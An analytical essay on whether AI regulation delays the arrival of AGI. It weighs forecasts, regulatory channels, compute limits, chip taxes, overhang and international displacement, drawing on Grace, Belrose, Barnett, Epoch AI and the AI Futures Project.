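# Does regulation delay artificial general intelligence, and does the regulator's goal matter?

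## What a delay to AGI means and how regulation could cause one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of companies, called frontier developers because they train the most capable current models, are trying to build it. Some governments already have laws for these companies, and many more have been proposed. Finding out whether such rules delay AGI, and by how much, requires comparing the date AGI arrives under a rule with the date it would have arrived without the rule, but nobody can observe both.

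Most discussion of these dates is about timelines, meaning the expected time until AGI. Forecasters usually give a timeline either as a probability for each year or as a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist.

The date of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Comparisons between forecasters tend to hide such differences. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted how well-known forecasters changed their minds, and defined AGI for all of them as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. It acknowledged that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

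The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, uses a higher standard than "skilled people". Its standard is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also tracks two earlier milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

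Even when people agree on the capability, they mean different things by "timeline". The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system with certain capabilities exists, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A law against AI doctors would delay the effect on hospitals but might not change the date of AGI.

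### Two goals a regulator can have

Delay-only regulation means rules whose maker judges success only by how long they delay AGI. An example would be a two-year ban on training any model with more computing power than the largest existing model used. The regulator would not mind that the ban stopped harmless models along with dangerous ones.

Good regulation means rules that aim to reduce harm while losing as little benefit as possible, and any delay is a by-product. For example, a law might require developers to test how much each new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and to fix any problems they find before release. A good regulator would be pleased if the testing took a day instead of six months, but a regulator whose only goal was delay would have failed.

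A rule's wording does not always reveal its maker's goal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four proposals for American law, the simplest of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. They want the pause as a stopgap because they are concerned about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though the rule alone could look like delay for its own sake. They would prefer a risk ceiling, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing such an outcome and the company must stay below a limit, for example 1 percent per month. A company with a strong safety case could continue improving its models. They call the pace of AI progress an "imperfect proxy" for what they care about.

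A regulator with the good goal can still choose a blunt delay. A regulator who only wants delay might back a testing law in the hope that the paperwork drags on. That regulator may also need less skill to succeed, since even a rule written with little understanding of AI can slow its development.

### Development and release

Under the definitions above, AGI arrives when the system exists, whether or not the public can use it. Developers finish a model before they sell it, so a rule can delay a product's release without delaying AGI.

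The gap between a developer's internal models and its public releases already affects how progress is measured. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a late-2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of research at the frontier developer Anthropic. When Anthropic's internal models are included in the chart, progress has clearly sped up. Someone who looks only at the public models can argue that there was one sudden jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Under regulation, someone who watched only releases could mistake a fall in the number of new products for a delay to AGI.

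This is why Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability are developed within a jurisdiction. Their proposed pause also covers internal models.

Release rules can still slow development indirectly. Sales pay for chips and staff, and developers can train on the data that customers generate, so blocking a product leaves less money and data for the next model. But it also frees the chips that would have served customers for use in research. One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* relies on the same trade-off. It would require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to run models for outside customers, leaving less for building new ones. By that logic, a ban on release might speed up development, at least until the lost revenue began to slow it.

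### Four channels, and the inputs they act on

AI progress has several inputs. One is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Another is algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Human researchers find these methods, increasingly with the help of AI systems that now do part of the research.

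That last input is now large enough to change forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration.

Regulation can reach these inputs through four channels.

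- Compliance cost is the money, staff, computing power and time that a rule takes from a developer. An engineer who spends a month preparing documents for an auditor does not spend that month on the next model.
- Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. It puts a wait in the developer's path, and the size of the delay depends on what else the developer can do in the meantime.
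- Research chilling is the loss of research that a rule does not forbid but makes riskier, costlier or less attractive. It works mainly on researchers, and through them on algorithms: a scientist who fears a lawsuit picks another topic.
- Limits on compute restrict how many chips a developer may have, or how much computing it may devote to a given purpose. They slow training, and they also slow the experiments by which researchers discover better algorithms.

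A single rule often uses more than one of these. Lifland and colleagues write that rules could also act on the supply of chips, human researchers, public deployments, and the incentive to do research, which a requirement to publish everything would weaken. They propose letting developers use a model to help with AI research only some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. This would slow research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, but a great deal once AI does most of it. The public would probably get each model before the laboratory could use it to build the next one, which reverses the usual order.

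### Three shapes of delay

Suppose that AGI is 60 months away if nobody regulates. (The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates.)

The first example is a law that makes developers wait six months for an approval, during which they can do no other useful work. AGI then takes 60 + 6 = 66 months. But if engineers can train the next model while the authority examines the last one, the same six-month wait might not delay AGI at all.

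A rule could instead slow all progress to 80 percent of its former speed without stopping anyone's work. The 60 months of work would then take 60 / 0.8 = 75 months. The slowdown factor, which is how many times longer the same progress takes, is 1.25. The resulting 15-month delay is longer than a full six-month stop because the slowdown affects all 60 months of work.

The last case is a complete stop of 12 months. Chips, money and ideas accumulate during the stop, so progress is faster than before when it ends. This catch-up is often called overhang. If it recovers half of the lost time, AGI takes 60 + 12 − 6 = 66 months. Lifland and colleagues describe some ways this could happen. During a pause, companies could generate training data and store it for later, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. A long international agreement could leave so much compute unused that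 progress would be very fast once the agreement collapsed.

How these compare depends on how far off AGI is.

| Restriction | AGI due in 60 months | AGI due in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month wait, no overlap with other work | 66 months (6 late) | 18 months (6 late) |
| Progress at 80 percent of its speed | 75 months (15 late) | 15 months (3 late) |
| 12-month stop, half of it recovered | 66 months (6 late) | 18 months (6 late) |

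The drag goes from causing the longest delay to causing the shortest. The last row also doesn't show how much harder it is to make up for a late stop. Making up six months requires working about 11 percent faster if 60 months of work remain after the stop, but twice as fast if only 12 remain. More of a late stop might therefore remain as delay, though a large enough stock of idle chips could reverse that.

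*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) examines a real case of progress running slower than forecast, with no regulator involved. *AI 2027*, a scenario their group published in 2025, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same stretch would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, so the end would slip much further than the beginning. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

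The arithmetic above treats the world as a single developer. A rule that binds only one country lets developers elsewhere continue, and restricted work may move to them, a shift called displacement. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months of raw capability. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. They conclude that American rules alone could delay AGI by at most a year or so unless China also regulates, while an international agreement could delay it by years and potentially decades. These estimates are judgements by people who favour pacing, but they show how much the length of a delay depends on which countries a rule binds.

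### What current forecasts assume about policy

Measuring a delay requires an estimate of when AGI would arrive without the rule. Published timelines are hard to use for this because many leave regulation out, and others include it without separating out its effect.

In the AI Futures Project's most recent forecast, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, so some of their medians for TED-AI seem to fall in 2027 and others later. All of these forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

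The group adopted that kind of condition explicitly only in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they thought more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns. They also acknowledged that some of them had been assuming no non-technical slowdowns, although their supporting documents implied that their forecasts allowed for such slowdowns.

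The AI Futures Project's older *Timelines Forecast* (2025) included an "all-things-considered" forecast that accounted for factors such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to that work, included likely government intervention among its considerations, reasoning that longer timelines give regulators more opportunities to step in. The medians from the group's older and newer forecasts don't form a trend, because some are forecasts of what will happen and others are forecasts of what would happen if nothing slowed AI development.

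The forecasts are also poorly suited to detecting a one-year delay, because they can move by years for reasons unrelated to policy. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report.

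Not everyone accepts the latest jump either. Zvi gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and adds that pacing or a pause would lengthen the timelines. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

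*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports much longer timelines. The institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so their unconditional median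 is later than 2050.

Those years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, not on an absence of regulation. Panellists who expect governments to slow AI down presumably gave later dates as a result, and the published medians do not show how much later. The panel's dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasters against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

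Forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms, fall in between. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited an aggregate of the two that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. Platforms like these generally score people on what happens, so the aggregate should account for whatever regulation participants expected at the time. It also predates the evidence that sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecast in November.

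The forecasters behind the 2027 and 2050 dates disagree about the technology and about what AGI is. Those disagreements could easily account for the whole gap between the dates, so the gap is not an estimate of regulation's effect. Adding a predicted delay to the panel's 2050 could count part of that delay twice, since the panellists may have already included some of it.

It would help to have two forecasts from the same people, one for a world with a given rule and one for a world without it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, prediction markets have been slow to offer such conditional questions partly because operators must refund everyone if the condition never comes true, and because the questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. AI forecasters will answer conditional questions on request, but in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year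 earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about causes. Governments are more likely to regulate AI harshly if it is advancing quickly and frightening people. Forecasters might therefore correctly expect AGI sooner in worlds with strict regulation than in worlds without it, even though the regulation delayed AGI in every world that had it. A model avoids this problem because its user can change the rule and hold everything else fixed. Lifland and colleagues did this with their own model, comparing the path of AI capabilities at full speed with the path under limits on how developers use their compute. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the model describes the way compute turns into progress.

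## The argument that slowing AI needs no skilled regulator

A common objection to regulating advanced AI is that governments don't understand it, so they will write the wrong rules. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) replied that ignorance matters much less when the aim is only to slow things down. Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Her essay goes through the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI, and it answers this one under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". Her argument has three premises.

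1. There are many more ways for a thing to work badly than to work well. Someone can wreck a car, or a country, while understanding much less about it than they would need to make it run well.
2. Clumsy rules tend to do damage of this kind. When regulators misjudge a field, the usual result is that many things in it go slower than people hoped.
3. A regulator who wants only delay needs nothing more than for things to go slower.

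If all three are true, a regulator who knows little about AI can still delay AGI.

Grace contrasts this with speeding up a particular technology, which might require understanding it. Good regulation also requires that understanding. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, writes that the harder question in AI policy is where the risk lies and whether a proposed fix targets that point. For instance, to write a useful law on AI and biological weapons, a regulator has to know which tests reveal the danger and which fixes hold up. A mistake about either can slow the industry without reducing the danger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that technology often changes too fast for the law to keep up, so even a well-targeted rule may stop addressing the risk.

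Some opponents of slowing AI accept that regulation is better at causing delay than at achieving other goals. *Risk of AI deceleration*, an essay against using regulation to stop AI research, concedes that rules tend to be good at slowing progress but objects that they rarely turn out as their proposers intended. That objection would not apply to a regulator who wanted only delay.

Grace "tentatively" expects that broad efforts would slow AI progress "on net, even if poorly aimed", and she presents the second premise as an impression. Her essay offers some support for it. When she ran a harmless survey, she found that European data rules and ethics review added perhaps more than half of the effort, though she may have misunderstood the rules. She also lists valuable technologies that caution or ethical concern has held back, including nuclear power, much medical research and geoengineering.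 But a list of technologies that people did slow down cannot show how often clumsy rules have that effect. Grace could go either way on whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, but leans towards yes.

The first premise also applies better to a car than to an industry. A car with a cut fuel line stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas AI companies will start working around a new rule immediately. How much a clumsy rule delays AGI depends on how well they get around it.

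### Rules that miss

A rule can burden AI companies without delaying AGI. If a law makes them label synthetic images, they lose some engineering time, but their research on more capable models continues much as before. To delay AGI significantly, a rule has to restrict an input that limits progress.

A more ambitious rule might not work as intended. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose expected companies to exploit loopholes in any legal definition of a frontier model. They might train models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than GPT-4 had, but use those parameters more efficiently. Such a rule would probably slow them down at first, but it could also speed up algorithmic progress by steering researchers towards efficiency.

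Matthew Barnett, whose writing on pauses Belrose recommends, made a similar complaint about the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training giant models. He thought the pause would do little to slow algorithmic progress. He expected companies that believed the pause would end to invest heavily, then start their training runs on the day it ended. But he thought halting semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have delayed everything by about a year. Neither measure requires much understanding of AI, but the second restricts something the whole field needs. A regulator that aims only to delay AI therefore needs little technical knowledge, but it still has to know, or guess correctly, what is scarce.

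Exemptions could also keep a law from slowing AGI. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* points out that American environmental law has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but lacks them for many similar renewable projects. If frontier developers won a similar exemption from an AI law, it could slow everyone else and leave the companies closest to AGI free to hire the people the law had put out of work.

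Grace's claim is about slowing "a broad area of activity", which does take less precision than slowing a narrow one. A rule that makes all computing expensive will affect some AGI research, but a narrow rule will do so only if the regulator picks the right target.

### Who would take over the work

Displacement limits how long a rule can delay AGI. Suppose the regulated developers would build AGI in 60 months without the rule, and the fastest unregulated developer would need 72. However much the rule slows the regulated developers, AGI arrives by month 72, so the delay cannot exceed 12 months. In general, if the regulated developers would build AGI in month R without the rule, the rule delays them by d months, and the unregulated developers would build it in month U, AGI arrives at the earlier of R + d and U.

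The rule can also change U, making it later if the outsiders had been copying the regulated developers, and earlier if staff and money move to the outsiders. Winter and Bullock warn that overly restrictive rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Belrose expects researchers to work remotely for foreign laboratories, and other governments to promote AI research to leap ahead. Even so, she assumes that progress outside the paused countries would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace". Her argument that a pause would make catastrophe more likely therefore allows for some delay.

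In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, guesses that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace answers that regulation or public distaste often slows things by much more than a year or two. She also argues that a rule can be useful even if it doesn't stop every dangerous project, since a partial obstacle can still cause delay.

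In American politics the worry is usually about China. Writers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank, argue that overly restrictive rules could drive talent and investment to rivals. They cite nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval and was outmatched within decades. The example partly supports Grace. Resistance slowed railways in China, apparently without much need for expertise, but it didn't slow them in the countries that were ahead.

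Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that no country can keep a lead in AI for long. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up lasting safety for a temporary advantage makes no sense. That may be a good reason to regulate, but a smaller gap also makes an American rule less effective at delaying AGI, because Chinese developers could take the lead sooner. Having fewer American models to copy would slow them down, though.

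Grace also answers that rivals might not take over at all. Human cloning and genetic modification of humans could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, even without an explicit agreement not to. Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from tax havens. Governments would gain from eliminating them together, but tax havens survive because any country that breaks ranks attracts so much capital. He expects the reward for breaking ranks on AI to be far greater.

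Which comparison fits better depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose whether to build AI. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units and neither takes anything from the other. One player's expected payoffs are as follows.

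| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, each player does best by copying the other when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, each does best by building, regardless of what the other does, which makes the game an ordinary arms race.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. She also reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, well inside the arms-race range. But the range depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Even at 5 percent, building alone is no longer worthwhile for a government that considers the catastrophe more than 17 times as bad as losing the race. One country could then keep its restriction without the other taking over, if both governments see the danger this way and each can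 tell that the other is holding back.

Getting other countries to join a pause is a lot to ask, and much of the argument over Belrose's essay was about whether it could happen. One commenter called their willingness to join the crux of the whole discussion. Others defended a pause as a stopgap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean a global agreement will follow, and that her critics also had to consider what happens if it doesn't.

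### Whether the lost time comes back

Belrose expects AI progress to catch up after a pause because most pause proposals would not restrict chip development. She assumes the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, developers could buy 2^(10/2.5) = 16 times as much for the same money, and after twenty years 256 times as much. If the pause ended all at once, they could use all the extra computing power for training immediately. A gradual end would soften the jump, but she doubts politicians would manage one. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computing would let them try many ideas and check their own work.

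*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looks for technologies in which steady progress paused because of an outside cause and then grew rapidly back to the old trend. It finds no good examples. Its author examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, record speeds rose very fast for two years. Even then, the record did not quite reach its old trend, and another pause followed. Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their progress paused for a technical reason, because the next generation needed three changes at once and most earlier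 ones had needed only one.

AI Impacts suggests some reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the ban a year later still prohibited some of them. A ban also deters investors, and if people expect it to last more than a few years, students choose other careers. AI is also a major market for advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow chip development too.

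This is decent evidence against assuming that developers would recover all the lost time, but the several hundred graphs make it look stronger than it is. Many had no clear trend, and the study gives no count of those with an outside pause, the only ones that test the idea. The American navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in the discussion of AI Impacts' study, though a navy's size depends more on international politics than on technology. AI also differs from cars and cables because it can help develop its own successors.

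The suggested reasons apply mainly to bans that are long or have no certain end. Investors and students have little reason to leave if everyone knows that training will resume in six months. Catch-up therefore seems most likely after a short pause with a known end date, which is the case Barnett described. Clumsy rules that nobody gets around to repealing may be more likely to cause lasting delay, and keeping them in place takes no skill.

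### Regulation that arrives anyway

Barnett also worries that restrictions could last. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. His examples include Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

He expected strict rules to come without a campaign by people worried about extinction. He reasoned that most people don't want AI to upend their lives and would see it improving over several years rather than overnight. Large AI data centres are also easy to monitor. He saw a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules that included sensible tests for deception by the most powerful models.

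Barnett thought regulation was coming anyway, so he wanted people to work on making it good. He feared that clumsy rules would become permanent. One of his examples is a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even where the copying itself was legal. Some critics argue that it discouraged cryptography research around the world and did little to stop piracy. Barnett's complaint makes the same point as Grace's second premise.

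If Barnett is right about the default, some of the delay from regulation would happen even without a campaign for it, so the campaign causes less delay than a comparison with no regulation would suggest. Events since 2023 have not clearly supported his forecast. Abiri writes that the American government presses its allies to deregulate, and that the House of Representatives voted in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though it was never enacted. Barnett's forecast runs to 2035 and could still come true, but a government can evidently resist the public pressure he was counting on.

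He also doubted that early delay was worth much. He said he would generally prefer 30 years with ten million AI safety researchers to 3,000 years with ten researchers. By that standard, losing a year of chip production in 2003 would have achieved almost nothing, and he thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018. A regulator who wanted only delay would still count each of these delays as a year gained.

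### Careful developers and safety research

A rule may slow some developers much more than others. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism from people concerned about safety would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would get to advanced AI first. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, says generic rules might likewise slow conscientious researchers more than slapdash ones.

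Regulation can affect careful developers more than careless ones, but how much more depends on the rule. An appeal to conscience affects only conscientious developers, while a cap on chip sales affects careful and careless developers alike. A duty to assess one's own risks falls in between, because an honest developer might spend months on the assessment and a dishonest one might spend only an afternoon.

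The effect on AGI then depends on whether the careful developers are ahead. If they are, slowing them delays AGI until the others overtake them. If they are behind, slowing them may change nothing. A regulator who only wants delay would be satisfied with a later AGI from a more reckless company, while a good regulator might consider that outcome worse than having no rule. Grace is less troubled by this prospect because, she argues, if advanced AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, the attitudes of the people who switch it on make little difference.

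Belrose worries that a pause would slow safety research too. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, and might need government approval for work that could also make AI more capable. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and, in her view, theoretical safety work achieved very little. Her example is dated, because researchers in a pause today would have far more capable models to study, but they still could not test their ideas on the next generation. Grace answers that time also helps in other ways. Politics and public opinion can change within a year, and a year's delay can help even if only a tiny part of the world's effort in that year is useful.

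Slower safety research could also lengthen a delay. Under a risk ceiling, for example, developers would take longer to show that they could safely continue. But Belrose argues that safety and capability research are almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, turned language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants. If she is right, a law that makes companies do more safety research could bring AGI closer.

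### Rules that speed a technology up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, believes regulation could have this effect. In *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI* (2023), he pointed to environmental rules for cars, which spurred advances in electric ones. He also cited a 1966 restriction on the US Army's use of fixed-wing aircraft, which "presumably" encouraged innovation in helicopters.

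Marcus then applied the idea to Chinese censorship. China bans chatbots that depart from the Communist Party's views, so its companies have to control their models' output. They might manage at first with large amounts of cheap manual labour, but eventually they would invest in neurosymbolic AI, which adds explicit facts and reasoning to neural networks. He thought this approach might also solve the problem of false statements, which he considered one of the main gaps in current systems. China could then reach AGI first because of its strict rules. He wanted Western countries to respond with high standards for truthfulness and strong penalties when AI systems defame people.

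Several steps in this chain are uncertain, and it had not led to a Chinese lead by 2026. The car example is stronger, but it shows engineers making faster progress on the technology the rules favoured. AI rules would speed up AGI in the same way only if they required something AGI needs. Rules requiring better reliability could well do that, but rules requiring labels on images would not.

Abiri argues more generally that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that unclear liability paralyses firms. He also cites a 2017 review of research on environmental regulation, which found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. Clear AI rules might similarly reassure customers and investors, and so bring in more money for chips and research.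 This would bring AGI sooner only if a lack of trust is holding frontier developers back and the extra money outweighs what the rules cost them.

Most of these benefits come from well-designed rules, so they are a smaller problem for Grace's argument, which is about badly designed ones. But a regulator who knows little about AI and wants only delay could still accidentally speed up AGI by passing a strict truthfulness standard.

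Grace's argument therefore supports the conclusion that a broad rule will probably delay AGI, even if its makers understand little about AI, when it restricts something scarce, applies to the developers who would otherwise take over, and has effects that outlast any catch-up. The exception is a rule that happens to push research towards something AGI needs. The premises don't establish how long the delay would be, and they would be equally true if it were a week or twenty years.

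## How much delay a limit on computing power buys

A government can limit AI developers' compute by taxing chips, capping how many chips a company may own, capping the size of training runs, or restricting how much compute goes into research. The delay from such a limit is easier to calculate than the delay from most other rules because researchers track how fast compute grows. Estimates still range from a few months to many years, and much of the difference depends on whether compute starts growing again once the limit is in place.

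### A one-off cut

Suppose the compute that goes into the largest training runs grows g-fold each year. A new rule divides it by k, after which it continues to grow at the old rate. Developers get back to their earlier level once growth has multiplied their compute by k, and that takes

ln(k) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. They stay that far behind the path they would otherwise have followed, but they don't fall any further behind.

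*Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, halving training compute would set it back by ln(2) / ln(5) = 0.43 years, or about five months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a delay of 4.6 to 6 months.

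Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. A developer can make up the difference by giving training a larger share of its chips or by training for longer, but it can't do either forever. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027. If training compute then grows only as fast as chip sales, a given cut in compute delays a developer almost twice as long as it would at the recent growth rate.

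| Compute falls to | Delay with fivefold yearly growth | Delay with 2.5-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 5 months | 9 months |
| A tenth | 17 months | 30 months |
| A hundredth | 34 months | 60 months |

Removing 99 percent of the compute causes only twice as much delay as removing 90 percent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies similar reasoning to the American lead. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so American companies that gave up a large share of their chips would lose less of their lead than people might expect.

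The delay to AGI would probably be shorter than the delay in compute. After a halving, a developer has the chips it would have had five months earlier, but it keeps everything its researchers have learned since. As long as growth resumes, the developer should never fall more than five months behind. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the combined growth would be 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the halving would delay AGI by only about three months. The delay could be longer if the cut also slowed later growth, for instance by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips.

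Compute growth may slow even without regulation. Larger projects need new data centres, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these longer waits would postpone that to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller. The leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total because they have been taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects total chip production to constrain them more directly within a few years. A regulator who limited compute during such a slowdown could easily get credit for a delay that would have happened anyway.

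### Chip taxes

A 100 percent tax on AI chips would double their price if sellers passed all of it on, so developers who kept their spending the same would buy half as many. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a worldwide tax of this kind would cause a one-time delay of about five months.

Even that delay would take time to build up, because the tax wouldn't affect chips that developers already own. Suppose a developer's compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without the tax. With the tax, the developer would have 70 percent as much compute after one year as it would have had without it, and 58 percent as much after two years.

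The delay is short mainly because spending grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold. If spending stopped growing, developers would have to wait about 1.7 years for better chips to make up for the tax.

Developers might not keep their spending fixed. A company that raised its spending by half in response to the tax would lose only two months. If investors withdrew money in response, so that purchases fell to a quarter, the delay would be about ten months. Sellers with large profit margins might also absorb some of the tax by lowering their prices.

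The tax would have to keep rising to keep slowing progress. If it doubled the price of chips every year, compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. A milestone that was 24 months away and needed only more compute would then take 24 × ln(5) / ln(2.5) = 42 months. By then, chips would cost 11 times as much as they would have without the tax. If only one country imposed such a tax, developers would have a strong reason to build their data centres elsewhere.

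### Slower growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly. They considered a commercial slowdown, but the calculation would be the same for one caused by a law. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

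In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better. When compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth. Slower compute growth therefore slows the growth of both factors by the same proportion. If compute took twice as long to double, so would the time horizon.

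Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. The prediction was that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies time horizon by the same factor, regardless of family. This relationship accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for inefficient training. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

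They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One with an 80 percent chance arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work remains when growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, the delays are longer still, and the one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

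These results assume that compute is what limits algorithmic progress. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI researchers could change the result much more, but the model explicitly assumes that they can't greatly speed up progress without more chips. METR's later estimate that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic makes that assumption harder to defend. The baseline also assumes that time horizon doubles every seven months, which now looks slow. If AGI arrived before compute growth slowed in 2028, the slowdown wouldn't delay it.

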